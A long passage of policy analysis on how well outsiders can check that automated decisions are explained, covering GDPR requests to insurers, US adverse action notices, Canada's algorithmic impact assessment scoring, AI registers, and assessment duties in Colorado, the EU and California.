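A lender that uses a language model can ask it why it recommended refusing an application, and will get a fluent answer. But that answer is more generated text, and the lender needs to test it like any other explanation, by changing the application, running the model again and checking whether the recommendation changes.

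### What insurers told 26 customers

Many people who ask for an explanation get too little information for these problems to arise. Researchers in five countries recruited home insurance customers to ask how automated decisions had set their premiums. Between December 2018 and May 2021, 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden each received a request from one customer. The customers all sent the same request in their own language, citing Article 15 of the GDPR, and did not mention the study.

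Two insurers never replied. The other replies took between two hours and two and a half months, and ranged from a few dozen words to more than 600. Insurers most often mentioned the customer's address, and many also listed details such as age or past claims. They rarely disclosed how much weight each factor had, and none explicitly explained how different data would have changed the price. Two Danish companies did better than most, listing the customer's own details and the exact discounts in the calculation. The researchers found no reply that seemed to cover everything likely to affect the premium.

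Some insurers disputed that they had made an automated decision. One Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an employee made the final choice. A Polish insurer said its software played only a supporting role. The researchers could not check these claims. Other companies cited business secrecy to withhold some details, although some of them were fairly open about the rest.

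The researchers could confidently fault only three of the 26 companies, and only for answering late or not at all. It was unclear how much the law required of the others. A company that sent three vague sentences might have complied, or might not have owed the customer any explanation.

The researchers used one customer per insurer because several identical requests might have alerted the company. This made the exchanges realistic, but the researchers could not compare two customers of the same insurer, which is the comparison Omar lacks. The volunteers came mostly from the researchers' own circles. All the requests came before the Court of Justice clarified the duty in 2025, so replies may have improved since. Home insurers were not unusually secretive, though. Sørum and Presthus (2020) had earlier approached 15 consumer companies, none of which explained its algorithms.

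### American lenders have to name a reason

The United States has a narrower duty that is easier to check. A lender that turns down a consumer's application must send the consumer an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give specific reasons or say that the consumer can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

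Regulation B, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires the lender to give its "principal reason(s)". Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

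The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose Lena's agency were an American lender with these figures:

| Points lost | Late payments | Changes of address |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 80 | 30 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 80 | 15 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 15 |

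The lender could truthfully list either late payments or changes of address first among its reasons for rejecting Lena, depending on whom it compares her with. She did worse than applicants who just passed only on changes of address. Compared with all applicants, she lost 60 more points for late payments and 15 more for changes of address, which makes late payments the main reason.

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to AI. The duty itself is still in force, because the guidance interpreted existing law. In 2022 the agency reminded lenders that they owe applicants an explanation even when advanced algorithms make the decision, as CU Times (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the agency's sample checklist of reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn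 Guidance* lists both documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. But one removes the "effects test", better known as disparate impact. An applicant may still learn from a notice that the lender relied on a factor that mostly hurts people like her, but Regulation B now gives her less basis for challenging it.

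Bank examiners can check the reasons better than applicants can, because they can compare many files. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The Federal Reserve had also warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending.

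### German fines over unexplained refusals

In Europe, data protection authorities can punish companies that fail to explain their decisions, and two German authorities have done so in cases involving credit cards. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 for not being transparent about an automated refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*.

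Hamburg's authority announced a larger fine in September 2025, in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). A financial company's software had rejected card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The fine was €492,000, nearly two-thirds of the total the authority had imposed that year. The authority had reduced it considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures, and the company accepted it. Thomas Fuchs, the city's data protection commissioner, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for them intelligibly.

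The Hamburg statement describes inadequate answers, not false ones. An authority can often spot an inadequate answer by reading the correspondence, but to find a false one it would have to examine the software or compare cases. The Hamburg customers also had good credit, so the refusals looked odd. Someone with a patchy credit record might have assumed the software was right and never asked for an explanation.

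### The case for explanations nobody can verify

In its *XAI Clinic Abstract* (2022), the research institute HIIG argued more broadly that explanations can help people appeal, make developers think about harmful side effects and give decisions more legitimacy, though it conceded that it was unclear what an explanation has to contain. The claim about legitimacy is the least convincing, since an explanation can reassure people without being true.

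The claim about appeals is much stronger, because an explanation can help someone correct a mistake even if it proves nothing about the system. Lena can spot a wrongly recorded move, have it corrected and ask for a new score, whether or not the agency has described its formula correctly. An American applicant can also check the credit report if one contributed to the refusal, because the notice must name the company that supplied it and the applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, according to *Adverse Action Notice*, from the consumer guide Credit Plainly.

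A stated reason also lets people contest a decision without understanding the model. Lena could tell a human reviewer that she moved for work and has never missed a rent payment. If the agency later defends the same decision on different grounds, she can show a court or regulator both explanations.

But she can correct only the facts she sees. If the software used a wrong employment record and the notice lists four other factors, the error stays hidden. A full list of the data would be more useful for finding such errors than a ranking of reasons, and would avoid the choice between explanation methods. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct it. Customers will be able to check every entry, but not whether the bank has left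 one out.

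## Government impact assessments and public registers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a risk questionnaire before it starts using automated decision software, whereas a company's explanation to an applicant comes after the decision and covers only her case. The department's answers produce a score, and higher scores require stricter safeguards. The questions and scoring rules are public, and they are much more specific than New York's "substantially assist" or Europe's "meaningful information". But each department assesses its own system, and outsiders have trouble finding out when a department hasn't completed the questionnaire.

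### Which systems the directive covers

A Canadian department can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer. According to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope, it covers software that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of someone's file, whoever makes the final decision, so nobody has to work out how much the officer relied on the software. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the guide, and a federal statute lists them, so outsiders know which ones have to comply.

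It is hard for outsiders to tell which systems the directive requires departments to assess. Software from before the April 2020 cut-off is exempt unless the department has since modified it significantly. New analytical capabilities or a different group of clients count as significant changes, but security patches and routine retraining do not. A department could therefore keep using a 2019 fraud model and retrain it every year without ever assessing it, provided the retraining had little effect on how the model worked. The department decides whether a change is significant, and an outsider would need the system's technical history to check that decision.

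The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, is exempt from the directive because of the statute that created the agency. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

### From answers to a level

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to mitigate it. The risk questions include whether a decision is reversible, whether the system uses personal information and whether it can explain its outputs. The points for these answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted and how it handles data quality, privacy and appeals, and are scored separately, with a maximum of 77.

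The two scores combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.
- The current score as a percentage of the maximum raw score determines the level, from I to IV.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction.

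The level then determines what the department has to do. The main differences in the 2023 text of the directive, from the Government of Canada, were these:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head |
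| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, and its secretariat runs the directive. In 2024, the secretariat proposed amendments that kept these differences but would also have required an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, to approve systems at Levels I and II (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024).

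### One point can remove the human decision-maker

Suppose a department wants software to assess applications for a disability benefit. It answers the risk questions and gets these scores:

| Section | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **98** |

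Its level now depends on the mitigation questions. With 61 points it just misses the deduction, and with 62 it qualifies:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Current score | 98 | 83.3 |
| Share of 169 | 58% | 49% |
| Level | III | II |
| Final decision | A human must decide | Software may decide |

One more point for mitigation removes the directive's requirements that a human decide whether someone gets the benefit and that the deputy head give approval. The department could keep both safeguards voluntarily, and another law might still require a human decision.

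The deduction has this effect on any project with a raw score between 87 and 99. It also lowers projects with raw scores between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. That range covers about half the scores that would otherwise lead to Level IV. A project in it needs one expert instead of two, and its own deputy head can approve it instead of the Treasury Board.

The case for rewarding mitigation is reasonable. A department that consults the people affected, keeps an audit trail and tests its data has probably reduced the risk, and the deduction encourages it to take these steps. But the deduction applies in full at 62 points and not at all below that, so a department with 20 mitigation points gets the same treatment as one with 61, and going from 62 to 77 earns nothing more. The deduction also lets a department exchange one kind of protection for another. Good privacy practices can help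 it reach 62 points, but they are a poor substitute for a human decision-maker when the software has misread a medical report.

Another problem is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation, because a department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. A team that never investigated a risk can score lower than one that investigated and found it. For example, a project with 87 raw points is at 51%, which is Level III. If the department doesn't know the answer to one question and the project loses three points as a result, it has 84 points, just under 50%, and falls to Level II.

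Readers also need to know which version of the questionnaire a department used. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126. A raw score of 40 was 32% of that maximum, which is Level II, but would be 24% of the current maximum, which is Level I. The questions have changed too, so comparing an old score with a new one is a poor way to tell which system is riskier.

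### Who checks the answers

Someone with a complete assessment and the weight of each answer could add up the points and confirm the level, but checking whether the answers were true would be much harder. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that the process relies on self-assessment, that departments don't have to work with the secretariat's team on the questionnaire, and that the quality of the results varies.

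Departments complete the assessment twice, once at the start of design and again before they start using the system. The first result guides the design, and the second should reflect what the department built. The instructions call for publishing the second as the final result. If a project moved from Level III to Level II between the two, the move could be legitimate, but the public might never learn which answers had changed.

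A few points on an assessment can change what a department must do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps prioritise employment insurance work reports a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put the system at Level I. At that level, the directive did not require the department to get an expert review, notify the people affected or carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups of people. If the department used the version of the assessment with a maximum of 126 points, the system scored 24%, and three more points would have brought it to Level II. The published result gives no sign that the department scored itself too generously, but an outsider would have to know the system well to rule that out.

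The directive's main outside check is peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks reviewers to start by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed it. This order is sensible because most of the directive's other duties depend on the impact level.

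But Level I systems, which have the fewest duties, don't need the expert review required at Levels II and III. If a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, no expert will look at the mistake. The secretariat could fix this by having someone review a random sample of Level I assessments, much as researchers have proposed for New York's bias audits.

The department also chooses the reviewers, signs the agreement with them and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends that it be fair, documented and, where possible, made to the reviewer's institution. It also advises departments to choose outside experts and to be wary of reviewing each other's work. These precautions are useful, but the arrangement lacks the licensing and inspection that support a similar one in financial auditing.

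Reviewers may see material including source code, evidence of bias testing and, where possible, the model itself, but they don't necessarily have to reproduce the system's results. The department can then publish their full report or only a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with them. Readers of the summary can't tell what the department left out.

Canada's government is better placed than the public to check these systems. The 2023 directive requires departments that use proprietary software to secure the government's right to test it, and to authorise outsiders to test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. Auditors of New York's hiring tools had no such right. The evidence for a proper check in Canada should exist if someone decides to carry one out.

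### One assessment, then five, then 18

Departments were slow to publish assessments after the directive took effect in 2019. An early count found just one. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the secretariat's data and AI policy team, reported in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that there were five by the time of that review, in 2022–23. They offered several explanations: the directive didn't cover older systems, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and some departments may not have known about the rule or which systems it covered.

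*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, later reported 18. That was more than three times the earlier count, but still few for a government with dozens of departments that handle benefits, permits, immigration and hiring.

None of these counts shows how many assessments there should have been. A department with nothing on the portal may have no automated systems, only old ones, or a new one that it never assessed. This is null compliance again, even though the directive has a broader definition and the list of institutions it covers is known.

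The penalties have not made much difference either. Bitar and colleagues describe consequences ranging from training for officials to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. At the time of their review, the secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. With so few published assessments, that could mean that departments were complying or that nobody was checking whether they did.

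### What the third and fourth reviews changed

The third review dealt with several gaps that had made the directive hard to check. The earlier text required departments to release their assessments but was unclear about when, so a department already using a system could say its assessment was still to come. It also required peer review but did not require departments to publish anything about it. Amendments that took effect on 25 April 2023 required departments to publish the assessment and either the peer review or a summary of it before using the system.

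This was an improvement. If someone can show that a department is using a new system to make decisions about people, and the portal has no assessment for it, the department has broken the rule unless it has an exception. Before 2023, the same facts proved much less. But the person still has to find out about the system from a source other than the portal.

The review also extended the directive to decisions about the government's own employees, after revelations that departments were using AI in hiring. Departments now had to test their models, as well as their data, for bias, and explain in the questionnaire why they wanted to automate a decision. They had until April 2024 to make existing systems meet the new requirements, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the text. The amendments also changed how often the directive is reviewed,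 from every six months to every two years.

One goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance. The secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before the department used the system, sign a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements. The secretariat would then publish a yearly overview of these summaries.

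A signature would show who was responsible if an assessment later turned out to be wrong. But the department would still be vouching for itself, and a department that overlooked the directive would probably overlook the summary too. The yearly overview would help more if it also listed the departments that had submitted nothing, and if those departments had to confirm that they had no systems to report.

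Other proposals would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the software after launch, and to use these records to correct problems. If officers overrode one recommendation in three, for example, the department would have evidence about the system that a questionnaire completed before launch could not provide. The secretariat also proposed ending the exemption for bodies that check on the rest of the government, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

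The 2023 text required departments to release government-owned source code, except for secret and other protected material. The secretariat proposed dropping this requirement because it applied to no other government software. That would have made outside checking harder, since researchers could use the code to test whether the assessment described the system correctly.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* said the secretariat planned to publish the amended directive in late spring 2025. *Policy Summer Reading List*, from the digital advertising trade association IAB Canada, reported an update at around that time. At least some of the compliance proposals appear to have survived, since the questionnaire's current instructions refer to approving assessments as well as updating them, and cite two reporting duties where the 2023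 text had one.

### Canada's register of 400 systems

A public register could reveal missing assessments by showing which systems exist. Canada published its first register of federal AI uses in November 2025, listing over 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The government presented it partly as a way to help departments avoid duplicating what others had already built.

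The 18 assessments equal less than 5% of the 400 systems, but that figure isn't a compliance rate. The count of 18 is older than the register, and departments have probably published more since. The register also includes early research and experiments, which the directive doesn't cover until they affect real clients. Other entries may be chatbots that direct people to websites, or software from before 2020. Conversely, the directive covers simple rule-based programs that might not appear in a register of AI. Missing assessments may account for some of the gap, but the totals don't show how much.

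Two more columns in the register could resolve this question. One would state whether the directive covers the system and, if not, why. The other would link to the assessment. Scassa, a law professor, suggested such links in *Canada's proposed AI Register* and noted that only some of the assessments that should be on the government's portal are there. Scassa also proposed that the register indicate whether a system had been evaluated, even if the evaluation was not public. A department, which can now publish nothing, would then have to make a statement that others could challenge.

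The Government of Canada describes the register as an early version assembled from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and requests under the access to information law. Departments checked the information. Some systems may therefore be in the register because a journalist or a member of Parliament had already asked about them, and a system that had never attracted attention would be easier to miss. The 42 institutions are fewer than half the number that the directive covers, and a reader can't tell which of the others have no AI and which have not reported any.

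The government promised public consultations in 2026, followed by regular updates from departments. These updates would reduce the dependence on outside questions, provided someone checked the departments that reported nothing.

### Inventories in New York, Britain and Washington

New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018, and some of its members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used. The city later asked its agencies to report their algorithmic tools. In 2020 the agencies reported 23, and the city published 16.

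Seven tools, or 30% of those reported, therefore did not reach the public list. There may have been good reasons to leave them out, but the example shows that a tool is listed only if an agency decides that it should be reported and a central office then decides that it meets the definition. People affected by an unlisted tool cannot learn about it from the list.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office later examined New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, audited the city's governance of AI in 2023 and found that it had no effective framework. Agencies had to report some uses of AI each year, but they had no rules or guidance on how to use it. Police officials told the auditors that they used only facial recognition technology that the federal standards institute had approved, but they had not reviewed the institute's results for that technology or decided how accurate it had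 to be. The public could read a correct inventory entry for such software without learning about these gaps, so an inventory is a poor substitute for an assessment.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, uses a more detailed format. It asks public bodies to publish a short summary of each tool for general readers and a longer technical description. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. That phrase has some of the vagueness of New York's "substantially assist", and the body using the tool is the first to decide whether the tool meets it.

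The standard was voluntary until 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the government's website in January 2025. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 32 of the 87 public bodies that responded said they were using AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one body can have many tools and some tools don't need a record. Even so, 33 records would be a small number for a whole central government, and making the standard mandatory had not quickly changed that.

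A presidential order of December 2020 told US federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies. Only five of the 20 had given complete information for every entry. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

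The American auditors could establish this because the order and its guidance specified what each entry should contain. Missing fields are easy to spot, but finding a system that an agency left out altogether is much harder, because auditors would have to search purchase records, budgets or the agency's own computers. A long inventory may therefore mean that the agency reports carefully, while a short one may need closer checking.

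### Who has used the published documents

Publication has nevertheless helped some people, including an immigration lawyer in Canada who has used published assessments in work for clients. A refused applicant may not know that software played a part in the decision. An assessment can show that the system exists, which stage of the application it affects, what data it uses and what an officer is supposed to do with its output. A lawyer can then request the right records and check whether the officer used the output as intended.

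The assessment doesn't have to be entirely accurate for this purpose. If the department stated that officers review every recommendation, but the applicant's file contains no sign of a review, the lawyer can use that statement against the department.

However, it took a specialist to use the documents, and few applicants would think to search a government data portal before appealing. The directive's duty to notify people that software is involved could help them, but the 2023 text didn't apply it at Level I. The amendments proposed in 2024 would have extended the duty to every level and required departments to publish a general explanation of each system and link to it from the assessment. Applicants would then learn about the software from the department deciding their case, without first having to find a lawyer who knew where to look.

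## Impact assessment duties in Colorado, the EU and California

Canada requires only government departments to carry out impact assessments. Colorado, the European Union and California each adopted a similar requirement that also covers private companies. Colorado repealed its requirement before any company had to complete an assessment, and the EU postponed its by 16 months. California's has been in force since January 2026, but companies don't have to file anything until 2028.

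### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. A factor was substantial if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". In New York, an employer can avoid the bias audit by giving the software's score the same weight as the interview. An employer couldn't have avoided Colorado's rules this way, because even a score with a third of the weight can change who gets the job.

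Developers of these systems, and the companies using them (deployers), had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and outputs, analyse the risk of discrimination and list the steps taken to reduce it. Some companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessments.

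Colorado's act did not prescribe a test. An assessment had to include "any metrics used" to evaluate performance, so a deployer that had not measured performance had no metrics to report. Two lenders with the same software could have disagreed about whether a risk was foreseeable, and an outsider would have struggled to show that either was wrong. The act also presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it met the act's requirements.

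The attorney general could require deployers to hand over any assessment within 90 days, but the act exempted these documents from the state's open records law. The public would have seen only a summary on each deployer's website of the types of system it used and how it managed the risks. Deployers that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general. The attorney general would therefore have had better evidence than New York's regulator, provided companies looked for problems and reported them honestly.

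### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024 and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Attempts to amend its substance failed in both the regular and special sessions in 2025. Lawmakers agreed only to delay the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group, convened by the governor, drafted a replacement for the state's AI Act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a shift from duties resembling the EU's to a disclosure model closer to state privacy laws. The draft would largely remove the requirements for yearly assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general.

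In April xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Department of Justice moved to intervene. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, reported this in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) and noted that the rewrite might leave the court little or nothing to decide.

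Sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, 12 days before the session ended. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026) reports that supporters cited the six months and hundreds of hours spent on it. Polis signed it on 14 May.

### What Colorado will require from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. A company whose software materially influences a consequential decision must:

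- give notice that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public posting;
- within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe the decision and the software's role in plain language;
- explain how the person can learn more, including the software's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used;
- let the person correct inaccurate personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores;
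- offer review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable"; and
- keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision.

The duty of care and the impact assessments are gone, but existing laws against discrimination still apply. Many health-care organisations are exempt from most of the act, and insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

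| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Users and developers of AI capable of altering a major decision | Users and developers of software that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
| What standard applies? | Reasonable care against discrimination, with a yearly assessment | Notices, explanations, correction and human review |
| What evidence exists? | Assessments, kept for three years after the system's final use | Notices to individuals and records of compliance |
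| Who checks it? | The attorney general, who could demand assessments | The attorney general; individuals see their own notices |
| What happens on failure? | A lawsuit by the attorney general, with a defence for companies that found and fixed the problem | A lawsuit by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new duties are easier to check than the old ones. An investigator can check whether a rejected tenant received an explanation within 30 days, whereas deciding whether a company had used "reasonable care" would have required a long argument in court. But it is now harder to establish who is covered. Under the old rules, an investigator could have shown that software was capable of altering decisions by examining its design and the company's scoring rules. Now she has to show that it affected the outcome, which requires knowing how the company reached a particular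 decision. The result can again be null compliance, because a landlord who sends no explanation may have broken the law or may have decided that the software didn't matter enough for the law to apply.

The new act also produces less evidence about discrimination. A woman refused a loan can correct her own file, but the lender doesn't have to examine whether its software refuses women more often than men. Developers must tell deployers about "known" limitations and risks, whereas the 2024 act required them to describe how they had evaluated the system. A developer that never tests for bias will know of fewer problems to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they had done none.

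Individuals cannot sue under the new act, so enforcement depends on the attorney general, as it would have under the old one. The legislature provided $46,190 for 2026–27, enough for an estimated 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general can skip the 60-day grace period if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 the office must report each year how many cases it filed, how many grace periods it offered and how many companies missed the deadline. These figures will measure the office's activity, but not the violations it did not catch. The grace period and the reporting duty expire in 2030.

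### When software "materially influences" a decision

The attorney general can write rules on what "materially influence" means, and in August the Department of Law proposed two alternatives. Both presume that software influenced a decision if it produced something like a score or recommendation about the person, the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company can then present evidence to the contrary. This improves on New York's rule because the company holds the records and would have to use them to show that the software didn't materially influence the decision.

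The alternatives differ in what counts as a trivial factor. Under Standard 1, the software's effect has to be "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, a factor can be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The company could support its case with evidence that someone with the right authority and expertise independently reviewed substantial other information.

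Suppose software recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, and the loan officer refuses them all. Without the recommendations, she would have approved ten, so the software changed ten decisions. Under Standard 1, the bank's best evidence would be a note of her own decision on each application, written before she saw the recommendation. Those notes would identify the ten. Under Standard 2, the bank could say that she read all 100 files carefully, but even if that were true, it wouldn't show which decisions the software changed.

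In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says the department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft dated 6 October. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which supported that choice but wanted the department to narrow the presumption. The Chamber argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer can independently reach the same answer as the software. The loan example supports this argument, since the presumption covers all 100 refusals and the software changed only ten. But without a presumption, someone outside the bank would have to identify those ten from records that only the bank can create.

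The Chamber also opposed two provisions that would give individuals more evidence. One would make companies name the sources of their data, including data brokers, schools and employers. The other would treat a score as personal data that the company must hand over on request. The Chamber argued that companies can't trace every source through their suppliers, and that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The first objection is reasonable for sources several steps removed from the company. The second is weaker when one applicant asks for a score, because a single score reveals little about the model. Many applicants who pooled their scores could learn more, but researchers would need the same information to compare how the software treats different groups.

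EPIC and two other advocacy groups raised the opposite objection. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Its lawyer Kara Williams made the same point at the public hearing on 26 October. Business groups at the hearing focused on conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

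The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. It said the department offered only a statement that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, so some companies may have only weeks to read them.

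### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, although the act classifies hiring software as high-risk. A bank would have to assess its credit-scoring model but not the program that screens its job applicants.

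The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do them. It must also describe the human oversight and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The act does not set a level of risk at which the organisation has to abandon the system.

The organisation then sends the results to a national market surveillance authority, using a template that the EU's AI Office must supply. The authority will know who has filed, but it doesn't have to approve the assessment or test the system. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database that is mostly public. Banks and insurers don't have to do this, so their customers may never learn what the assessments found.

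The penalty for failing to do an assessment is unclear. The AI Act lists duties for which a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. That list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but omits the assessment duty in Article 27. National governments can set their own penalties, so the penalty may vary by country.

Amendments in 2026 delayed Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028 to meet the act's requirements. Systems already on the market at the start date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that buys a scoring model in November 2027 might therefore never have to assess it. Canada's directive has a similar gap for older systems.

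The amendments otherwise changed little about who must do an assessment, what it contains or who receives it. A developer can declare that software of a type on the act's list is not high-risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The original act required the developer to register that claim. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but national governments and the European Parliament kept it. Outsiders should therefore be able to find and dispute many of these claims, which they can't do when a New York employer privately decides that its software is out of scope.

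The amendments also help companies test for bias. The original act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new legal basis extends this to deployers and to other AI systems. Missing demographic data made many of New York's bias audits unreliable, so this change could improve the evidence considerably. However, companies are generally not required to collect the data, so they can still avoid finding out whether their systems are biased. The original safeguards also barred companies from giving others access to the data. If regulators apply that condition strictly, an outside auditor may have to rely on the company's own calculations.

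### California's yearly filing

California's privacy agency wrote its assessment duty into data protection rules. A business must complete a risk assessment before it begins certain uses of personal information, including selling it, processing sensitive information and using automated technology to make significant decisions. For uses that began before 2026, the deadline is the end of 2027.

The rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives the thresholds as revenue of about $28 million a year, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue, so the first threshold is fairly easy to check.

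The definition of automated technology is harder to audit. It covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business makes the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company can therefore leave this category by adding a qualified reviewer. An applicant can't easily tell whether the reviewer does the work, a difficulty Uber's drivers also had. The company may still need a risk assessment for another reason, such as selling the applicant's data.

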